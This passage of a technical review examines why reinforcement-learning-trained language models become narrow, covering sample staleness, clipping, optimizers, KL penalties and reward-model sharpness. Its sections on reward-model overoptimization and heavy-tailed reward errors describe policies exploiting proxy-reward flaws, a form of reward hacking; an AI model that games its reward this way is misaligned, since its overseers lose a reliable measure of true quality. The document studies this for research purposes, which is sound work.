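| 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 | Early collapse |
| 256 | 64 | 4 | 1 | Early collapse |
| 64 | 64 | 4 | 4 | Early collapse |

The most informative comparisons are between the first and fourth rows and between the second and third. The two runs in each pair use the same number of prompts per update and have generated the same amount of data after any given number of updates. They differ only in when they generate answers: one run does so before every update, while the other makes four updates before generating more. Entropy collapsed early only in the runs that used older answers.

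These curves are plotted against rounds, so at any given round the runs with four updates per round have made four times as many updates as those with one. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because entropy fell to very small values within a few rounds in the runs that split or reused a 64-prompt batch, while in the run in the first row it declined gradually and the run was still improving much later. After 2,700 rounds, that run solved 69.2% of AIME 2024 problems in a single try, averaged over eight samples. The runs with fresh samples also ended with better test scores than their counterparts with older samples. The collapsed policies were therefore narrower than they had to be to reach their accuracy, although this comparison also uses test scores and does not match the policies on training reward.

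Stale samples seem to act mainly through clipping. In the run from the third row, raising the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.25 or 1.265 prevented the collapse and improved test scores. Raising it to 1.28, the value Yu and colleagues recommended in *DAPO*, made entropy rise sharply and brought no improvement. A change of a few hundredths in the bound reversed the effect, so stale samples alone do not always narrow a policy.

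### Batch size, temperature and training data

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* found similar entropy curves across runs with 16, 32 and 64 prompts per batch, and also across runs with 4, 8 and 16 answers per prompt. All of these runs made one update per batch, and entropy collapsed in none of them. If sampling noise were the main cause of collapse, entropy should fall faster with smaller batches, since a fourfold change in batch size should change the sampling variance by about the same factor. Noise therefore probably has a small effect on average entropy at this learning rate. It could still determine which of two equally good answers becomes more likely on a particular prompt, since entropy falls equally whichever answer the policy favors.

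Sampling temperature has a larger effect, but of a different kind, because it changes the sampling distribution directly. Generating answers at a temperature of 0.6 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales, so reference odds of 5 to 3 become about 2.3 to 1 before training begins. At this temperature, entropy either started very low or fell to near zero within about 100 steps. Some of that narrowness was present before training, so researchers looking for excess concentration should sample the reference model and the trained policy at the same temperature.

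Jin and colleagues also trained on subsets of their 17,000 prompts. The final entropy was 0.118 with all the prompts, 0.029 with 616 picked at random, and 0.024 with 616 from a few clusters of similar problems. Clipping can't explain this fall, because they kept one update per batch. Jin and colleagues attribute it to lower diversity in the data, and subsets of similar problems did end with lower entropy than random ones at four of the five sizes. But these differences were small compared with the effect of subset size. If the runs had the same number of steps, the model also trained on each of the 616 prompts about 28 times as often as it did with the full set.

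The model trained on the 616 similar problems had higher single-try accuracy than the model trained on all the data (45.1% vs. 44.1%) but solved fewer problems in 64 tries (69.6% vs. 74.4%). A developer could therefore get a narrow policy from a small dataset even with fresh samples and no clipping.

### Learning rate and lag in asynchronous training

Sample reuse always adds updates, whereas asynchronous training can vary the age of samples without adding any. In asynchronous training, some machines generate answers while others update the policy. This saves time when a few answers are very long, but it means that the answers come from a policy that is several updates old.

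In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the age of samples together. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on the MATH problem set with AdamW and sent the latest policy to the generating machines every 8, 16 or 32 updates. By "collapse" they mean a sudden, severe drop in reward, not in entropy. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

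| Learning rate | New policy every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

The runs that collapsed matched the small-step theory's prediction about the learning rate. They all collapsed when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so a lower rate only delayed collapse. The match is exact partly because Song and colleagues recorded collapse only when the generating machines received a new policy. With the highest learning rate and a new policy every 32 updates, the earliest collapse they could record was at update 32.

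This doesn't explain the stable runs. With the sampling policy refreshed every 32 updates, a run with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ did not collapse in about 1,400 updates. By then its cumulative learning rate was about 3.5 times the level at which runs with higher learning rates had collapsed, and its reward was still high. So when samples are old, a lower learning rate can change the outcome of a run, not only its speed. The boundary between stable and collapsing runs depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between refreshes, which is roughly how far the policy can move before it gets fresh samples.

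Most of these results come from one run per setting, although three runs of the 3B model with a new policy every 32 updates collapsed at the same times. The results also cover only reward, so they do not show whether the policies became too narrow. A policy whose reward has collapsed is not close to the KL-regularized optimum, but it could be repeating one wrong answer or writing nearly random text.

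Other studies also find that old samples harm training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) limits the age of samples, measured in policy updates, and finds that a looser limit slows early learning. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) separates the lag that arises when the policy changes while the model is still writing an answer from the remaining lag. Reward fell steadily as either lag increased, even with a method designed to tolerate old samples. Since old samples slowed progress, it is less likely that they narrow a policy just by moving it further.

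The proposed causes could affect concentration, though the experiments were not designed to measure it. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports a collapse when training on samples ten updates old, and attributes it to a few answers dominating each update. Importance weights can become very uneven when the policy has moved away from the one that generated the samples, so a large batch has the effect of a much smaller one. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that updates with a fixed clipping interval become increasingly brittle as the lag between the two policies grows. Either problem could favor whichever correct answer carried the most weight, but testing this would require measuring the odds between correct answers with equal reward.

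### Why Adam doesn't follow the calculated path

The exact results for softmax policies assume plain gradient steps, also called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the gradients come from samples. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the parameter by

α · m / ( √v + ε ),

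where α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Dividing by √v gives parameters with small gradients larger steps than they would get from SGD.

If the gradients are exact and each answer has its own logit, Adam's first step raises A's and B's logits by the same amount. Later steps do too when ε is negligible, because A's m and √v both stay 5/3 times B's. The odds of A to B therefore stay at 5 to 3, as they do under natural gradient.

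Sampling brings back some of the drift because v then includes gradient noise. The table shows the initial rate at which A's logit rises divided by the rate for B's, once the running averages have settled. The hard prompt is the earlier one, where A and B start with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.003.

| Update | Running example | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, on average | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Adam, one sampled answer per step | 1.15 | 1.29 |
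| Adam, exact gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For rare answers, the gradient noise grows with the square root of the answer's probability, while the average gradient grows with the probability itself. Adam therefore changes each answer's logit at a rate roughly proportional to the square root of the answer's probability, which is between the rates under the ordinary and natural gradients.

None of this carries over directly to a language model, because each parameter affects many tokens and prompts. Its v pools gradients from all of them, so it can't cancel the difference between A and B on one prompt. If v hardly varied across parameters, Adam without momentum would behave almost like SGD, and A would again gain on B, but if v varied a lot, Adam could change the odds in either direction. The calculations for plain gradients show why a policy might lose equally good answers, but they don't predict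 how quickly that would happen under AdamW.

Adam also changes how far the policy moves in a given number of training steps. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches perfect success, so SGD slows down. Adam rescales small gradients, so the policy can keep moving at nearly the same speed. For the same reason, multiplying every reward by a constant has almost no effect under Adam when there is no KL penalty.

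### Comparisons of AdamW, SGD and Muon

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2026) tested which parts of AdamW matter by training three models with GRPO under four optimizers. Compared with AdamW, SGD with momentum drops the division by √v, RMSProp drops the momentum, and plain SGD drops both. The table gives average accuracy on six math and science benchmarks, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens.

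| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2% | 56.8% | 57.7% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.6% | 29.6% | 27.9% | 28.4% |

No optimizer was consistently best, so researchers could train policies with SGD, whose updates are closer to the theory, and reach similar accuracy. This makes it practical to test Adam's effect on concentration directly. However, the comparison was of accuracy, and policies with similar accuracy can differ in entropy.

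On coding problems, Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how often Qwen3-1.7B succeeded within ten tries, sampling at a temperature of 0.2. Average single-try success was 50.5% with SGD and 41.8% with AdamW, but success within ten tries was closer, at 61.2% and 59.6%. Extra tries therefore helped the SGD model less. Its answers may have been less varied, but a model that succeeds more often on the first try also has less to gain from further tries. The low temperature also hides much of the variety in either policy.

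The same paper found that AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, while SGD changed about 0.01%. These percentages don't show which optimizer kept the policy closer to the reference model, because changing a few parameters can greatly change an answer's probability. Part of the difference in the percentages arises because low-precision storage rounds very small updates to zero.

They suggest that Adam's scaling might matter less in reinforcement learning because the standard deviation of √v across parameters was about 22 times larger in supervised training. But Adam divides by √v, so the effect of its scaling depends on how much √v varies relative to its average. If every gradient were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would fall by the same factor, but Adam would still scale the parameters' updates relative to one another as before. The large difference in how many parameters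 changed suggests that the scaling still has a strong effect on the update.

*When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across the directions of each weight matrix. The paper includes several learning rates for AdamW because the optimizers differ in both the size and distribution of their updates, and an entropy comparison at a single learning rate would not separate the two effects. All the runs used the same KL penalty and clipping settings, so they would be a good basis for comparing entropy at equal divergence from the reference model.

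### Runs with a KL penalty

The experiments on how updates per batch, sample age and batch size affect entropy all ran without a KL penalty, so they can't show whether a penalty would have corrected the drift.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* includes one comparison of training with and without a KL penalty. Starting from a partly trained model, the researchers continued training with β at either 0.001 or zero, using k3 in the loss. With the penalty, the divergence from the reference model fell rapidly toward zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving, so they trained their released models without it.

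For long answers, the divergence would be near zero both at the optimum and if the policy had returned to the reference model. If we treat each answer as a single choice, the optimum at β = 0.001 succeeds more than 99.9% of the time on any prompt that the reference model can solve. For a prompt that the reference model solves once in 16 tries, the optimum's divergence from the reference model is log 16, or about 2.8 for the whole answer, which is less than 0.001 per token over 5,000 tokens. If the plotted divergence is an average over tokens, as is common, it can't distinguish the reference model from the optimum. The stalled accuracy probably reflects slower training or worse generalization rather than the optimum itself, as in Cui and colleagues' runs with a penalty.

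The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of the learning rate. Jin and colleagues, the Skywork team and Liu and colleagues, in a comparison of training techniques on Qwen3 models, all set it to 10⁻⁶ (as a peak value in Jin and colleagues' runs), so their results can't show how it affects entropy. Song and colleagues varied it but measured reward, not entropy. A controlled test would put a correct KL penalty in the reward, make one update on each batch so that clipping has no effect, and train at several learning rates with both SGD and AdamW. Comparing the entropy among correct answers at equal reward would then show whether step size and optimizer change how concentrated the policy becomes or only how fast it trains.

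## Reward model sharpness against optimization error in preference-trained models

A verifiable reward is the same for all correct answers, but a learned reward model will usually score one of two equally good summaries slightly higher. A small β turns that difference into large odds in favor of the higher-scoring summary. A narrow policy could therefore be close to a narrow optimum or the result of poor optimization.

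### How small scoring differences become large odds

A reward model is sharp if its scores vary a lot, relative to β, among answers that people would rate alike. Developers fit reward models so that, when two answers' scores differ by g, the model predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring one with odds of exp(g). If the two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the KL-regularized optimum produces the higher-scoring one over the other with odds of exp(g/β), which is the preference odds raised to the power 1/β.

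| Predicted share who prefer the higher-scoring answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55% | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 520 million to 1 |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 3,300 to 1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |

If 45% of readers prefer the second of two answers, the optimum at β = 0.05 produces it only once in 56 samples, even when the reward model predicts preferences perfectly. Scoring errors have the same effect. If readers are evenly split but the reward model predicts that 55% prefer the first answer, the optimum favors that answer by 55 to 1.

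The effect grows when there are many answers. Suppose the scores of a large set of equally good answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and are unrelated to the answers' reference probabilities. The optimum's entropy is then σ²/(2β²) nats lower than the reference model's. At β = 0.05, a σ of 0.1 lowers entropy by 2 nats, which is like keeping one answer in seven. A σ of 0.3 lowers it by 18 nats, like keeping one in 66 million. Doubling β divides the entropy reduction by four.

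Researchers could measure a reward model's sharpness directly on prompts with many equally correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes such prompts, for example "Name a color of the rainbow." If a reward model's highest and lowest scores for the seven colors differed by 0.5, the optimum at β = 0.05 would favor the highest-scoring color over the lowest by about 22,000 to 1, assuming the reference model gave them equal probability.

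### What each explanation predicts

If a sharp reward model causes the concentration, samples drawn from the KL-regularized optimum without training should be as narrow as the trained policy's, and raising β should restore diversity. If optimization error causes it, PPO should produce narrower samples than best-of-n selection or weighted sampling when all three use the same reward model and reach the same average score.

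Testing the prediction about β may not separate reward sharpness from optimization error. A larger β moves the optimum toward the reference model, but it also reduces the optimizer's drift toward likely answers, so an increase in diversity would fit both explanations. A decrease would be hard to explain by sharpness.

Best-of-n is also a limited test because it ignores the size of score gaps. Doubling every gap makes the KL-regularized optimum much narrower but leaves best-of-n unchanged. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but not necessarily for policy-gradient training. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model, because the answer has to appear among the n samples. So even if best-of-16 is broader than the PPO policy,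 the optimum for PPO's β could be as narrow as that policy.

A fair comparison of best-of-n with the KL-regularized optimum matches their average scores. With normally distributed scores, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 1.84 from the reference model. The KL-regularized optimum with the same average has a divergence of 1.56, so best-of-n is a reasonable approximation of it. But best-of-n doesn't protect against a bad reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, warns that a larger n makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

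### Summaries after PPO and best-of-n

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) came close to running this test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and ran PPO with β = 0.05 and four updates per batch. They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model.

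To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and scored how much the summaries differed in word sequences and in meaning. PPO's summaries were much less diverse than the supervised model's on both measures. A third measure, the number of contradictions between summaries, did not differ meaningfully. They repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of language models, using best-of-64. The table gives the results for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

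| Diversity measure | Supervised model | PPO | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| Meaning, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
| Word sequences, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would score about 1/16, or 0.06, on word sequences, so the PPO policy's score of 0.07 means that it wrote nearly the same summary every time.

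Kirk and colleagues compare the diversity of best-of-n and PPO only across different posts. For LLaMA, best-of-16 was about as diverse as the supervised model or more diverse, while PPO was slightly less diverse. They conclude that using a reward model can't fully explain PPO's loss of diversity. But diversity across posts is weak evidence about collapse on a single post. A policy that memorized one summary per post would still write different summaries for different posts, and the OPT policy in the table comes close to this.

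We can partly fill the gap in the table by calculation. If the supervised model gives no summary a probability above one in a million, best-of-64 gives none a probability above 64 in a million, so 16 samples would almost never include the same summary twice. The selected summaries could still share favored phrases, but they could be near-copies of one text only if the supervised model already often wrote such near-copies.

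Best-of-n, the broader method, also did better on quality in most of these comparisons. GPT-4 rated best-of-16 above PPO on Reddit summaries and on news articles, and a separate reward model rated best-of-64 above PPO for the largest OPT model. On a second task, following instructions, PPO beat best-of-16. PPO may have scored higher on the reward model it was trained on even where other judges rated it lower, so these comparisons do not hold reward equal.

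### How much narrowing the reward could justify

By a rough calculation, PPO would have to raise the average training score by almost nine standard deviations for its narrowness to be optimal. Suppose a summary has 40 tokens and the supervised model's entropy is 1 nat per token, or 40 nats in total. If scores are normally distributed, the optimum that raises the average score by m standard deviations lowers entropy by m²/2, so losing all 40 nats requires m ≈ 8.9.

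Best-of-64 raises the average score by about 2.3 standard deviations, and even best-of-60,000 would raise it by only about 4.3. PPO can find high-scoring texts that the supervised model would almost never write, so a gain of nine standard deviations is not impossible, and real scores may not stay normal that far from the average. But if the gain was five standard deviations, the optimum with the same score would have lost only 12.5 of its 40 units of entropy and would almost never repeat a summary.

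The same calculation makes sharpness look more important if we hold β fixed instead. At β = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.45 in reward scores across the supervised model's summaries would concentrate the optimum on a handful of texts. A score gap of 0.45 means the higher-scoring summary is preferred only 61% of the time, so ordinary differences in quality could produce this spread without any scoring errors.

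The objective may therefore have favored near-total collapse in these runs. But an exact optimizer would narrow the policy gradually as its score rose, so a policy that became nearly deterministic after a modest gain in score would still be too concentrated.

### Raising the KL penalty

Kirk and colleagues also trained LLaMA policies with different values of β. A higher β lowered the diversity of summaries for the same post and generally made the summaries worse. A sharp reward model predicts the opposite effect on diversity. Even if the optimum had been nearly a single summary at every β they tried, diversity would have stayed low instead of falling.

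The optimum can lose entropy as β rises if the reward favors answers that are rare under the reference model, because a larger β moves probability back toward the common ones. This explanation is unlikely here, since the supervised model was far more diverse than any of the PPO policies and the optimum must approach the supervised model's diversity as β becomes large.

The result comes from only one sweep on one task with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and Kirk and colleagues do not explain it. The estimate of the KL penalty varies from sample to sample, so a larger β may have added enough noise to make PPO's updates worse. That would be an optimization error, but one specific to their setup.

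### Reward and divergence in Gao and colleagues' experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared PPO with best-of-n on the score that both maximized. They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, and optimized GPT-3-style policies against the proxies. Most experiments used policies with 1.2 billion parameters.

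As the policies moved away from the starting model, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d),

PPO: d · (a − b · log d),

with different constants a and b for each method and reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits win rates for methods such as DPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' work as the closest empirical precedent for its own.

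PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise either score by the same amount. Because the two methods shared a reward model, its sharpness can't explain the difference. PPO must therefore have been below the frontier, as it was in Rafailov and colleagues' comparison with DPO.

As in that comparison, PPO's falling below the frontier doesn't show that it became too narrow. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize, because a policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward. The methods' gold scores were closer when compared at equal proxy scores than at equal KL. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

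Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. But at equal divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, so the runs without a penalty got less proxy reward than was possible at that divergence. This is further evidence of optimization error, though they warn that the result may depend heavily on PPO's settings.

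They did not measure diversity, so their finding also doesn't mean that a penalty and early stopping preserve it equally well. In the running example, only the penalty eventually restored the reference odds.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Sharpness matters most among ordinary answers whose scores differ slightly. A reward model can also fail by giving a few answers enormous scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not contain such errors if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential function.

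Suppose one in a trillion of the reference model's answers has a reward error above a million. A policy that produces such answers once in a million tries gains at least 1 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00001. If the error distribution has a heavy enough tail, favoring ever rarer and more extreme answers can make the average reward arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small. True quality then stays at about the reference model's level.

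If rewards are heavy-tailed, the normalizer Z in the closed form is infinite for every β, so the KL-regularized optimum does not exist. Real reward scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, because a language model with a limited text length has finitely many possible answers. Kwa and colleagues therefore ask whether scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that a policy can reach.

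*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimum's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. The paper also tests two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random text and on text from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed in most of these tests, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores found only texts so improbable that a policy producing the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

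These results concern quality, which does not determine diversity. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, yet they make the optimum narrower without limit as β approaches zero. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy matches the reference model in all but one answer in a million, so diversity scores would not change. Heavy tails are therefore a serious problem for the KL penalty but a poor explanation for policies that repeat themselves. Kwa and colleagues add that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good result.

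### Reference models that are already narrow

The KL penalty pulls the policy toward the supervised model, which may already have lost much of the pretrained model's diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks two series of models that went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The Think models lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct models lost it mainly during DPO.

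The Think model lost diversity before reinforcement learning, so comparing only the finished model with the pretrained one could lead a researcher to attribute that loss to reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think model kept 36% of the pretrained model's diversity on grade-school math, where it was 92% accurate, and 54% on geometry, where it was 50% accurate. Some of this loss may come from giving fewer wrong answers. DPO slightly increased the model's diversity on three math and coding tasks.

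The Instruct result shows that preference training can narrow a model without PPO, but it doesn't identify the cause, because DPO fits a policy to a fixed set of comparisons and can also miss the optimum for its data. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions differently from the diversity of complete outputs, so the stage that appears responsible can depend on which kind of diversity is measured.

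A reference model can also become narrow by training on another model's answers. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview that attributes the loss of variety to preference learning, notes that models without RLHF can pick up the same habits from text written by ChatGPT. This may have affected Kirk and colleagues' instruction-following test, where they saw no meaningful difference in diversity between models. The supervised model in that test was trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect instead that their diversity measures don't suit long answers.

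### Early reports that blamed RLHF

One of the best-known early reports of collapse described a model trained without RLHF. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. It examined OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which, for example, strongly favored 97 when asked for a random number. The author later corrected it after multiple credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI used the same human feedback data in a "similar but slightly different" method.

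*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post, reports that that method was supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. The post also tests the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 on the same prompts. The preference for 97 did not reappear, and across several prompts the pretrained model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones. The post covers only a handful of prompts, and OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only some tokens.

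A commenter replied that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than text-davinci-002's, and that next-token entropy could miss this similarity. A model may word each sentence in many ways yet end every story with a wedding party, as an earlier model trained to write positive text did. A sharp reward could explain that example. If a sentiment classifier scores weddings slightly above other happy events, a small β makes weddings the best ending for almost any story.

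The corrected history of text-davinci-002's training offers some support for the view that the training target, rather than optimization error, makes policies too concentrated. Imitating highly rated samples uses no policy gradient or ratio clipping, so if that step caused the model's collapse, selecting for ratings was enough to narrow it. But OpenAI never published enough detail to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the other training data.

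### Tests on newer models

Recent work more carefully measures how reward-based training affects diversity, but many of its comparisons don't separate reward sharpness from optimization error. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models to produce answers that make different trade-offs between several rewards, and compares them with GRPO models trained to maximize a single weighted sum. When the researchers used that same sum to pick the best of k answers, GRPO's score soon stopped improving as k grew because its answers were nearly duplicates, while the new method's score kept improving. As with MARA, this improvement doesn't show whether GRPO's narrowness came from the reward or the optimizer.

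*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) includes a small best-of-n test on Llama-3.1-8B, in which choosing the better of two answers did not reduce the variety of words across a whole dataset. With one of the two watermarks tested, the share of distinct words went from 0.100 to 0.103. This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' results across different posts, but it has the same weakness. Best-of-2 also has a divergence of at most 0.19 from the reference model, so a collapse was very unlikely.

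*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) provides a more useful method, although it studies image generators. It measures the value of a model trained with reinforcement learning by how many base-model samples best-of-n would need to match it. It also cites a concurrent comparison where reinforcement learning's gains shrank or reversed on new prompts when n was large.

### Which explanation fits better

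At equal reward, the evidence moderately favors optimization error over a sharp reward model as the explanation for the extra concentration. Kirk and colleagues found that their policies produced near-copies of one summary where best-of-64 would have kept many different ones, and that raising the KL coefficient β made the policies less diverse. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same score. A sharp reward model explains none of these results well. However, Kirk and colleagues did not match their policies on training reward, Gao and colleagues did not measure diversity, and both used models much weaker than current ones.

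Reward model sharpness is still a good explanation for why these policies would eventually become narrow. At β = 0.05 or below, ordinary score differences make the optimum itself nearly deterministic, so a policy trained for long enough would lose its diversity even if PPO were fixed. Lasting diversity would also require a larger β, a reward model that scores equally good answers more evenly, or a different objective.

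To separate reward model sharpness from optimization error, a researcher could train a policy with PPO and find the n at which best-of-n sampling from the reference model earns the same average score from the same reward model. They would then compare the diversity of 16 answers per prompt from each method. If the matching n were 64, the best-of-n answers would require 1,024 reference samples per prompt. Repeating the comparison at several values of β would show how much of the remaining narrowness changes with the optimum.
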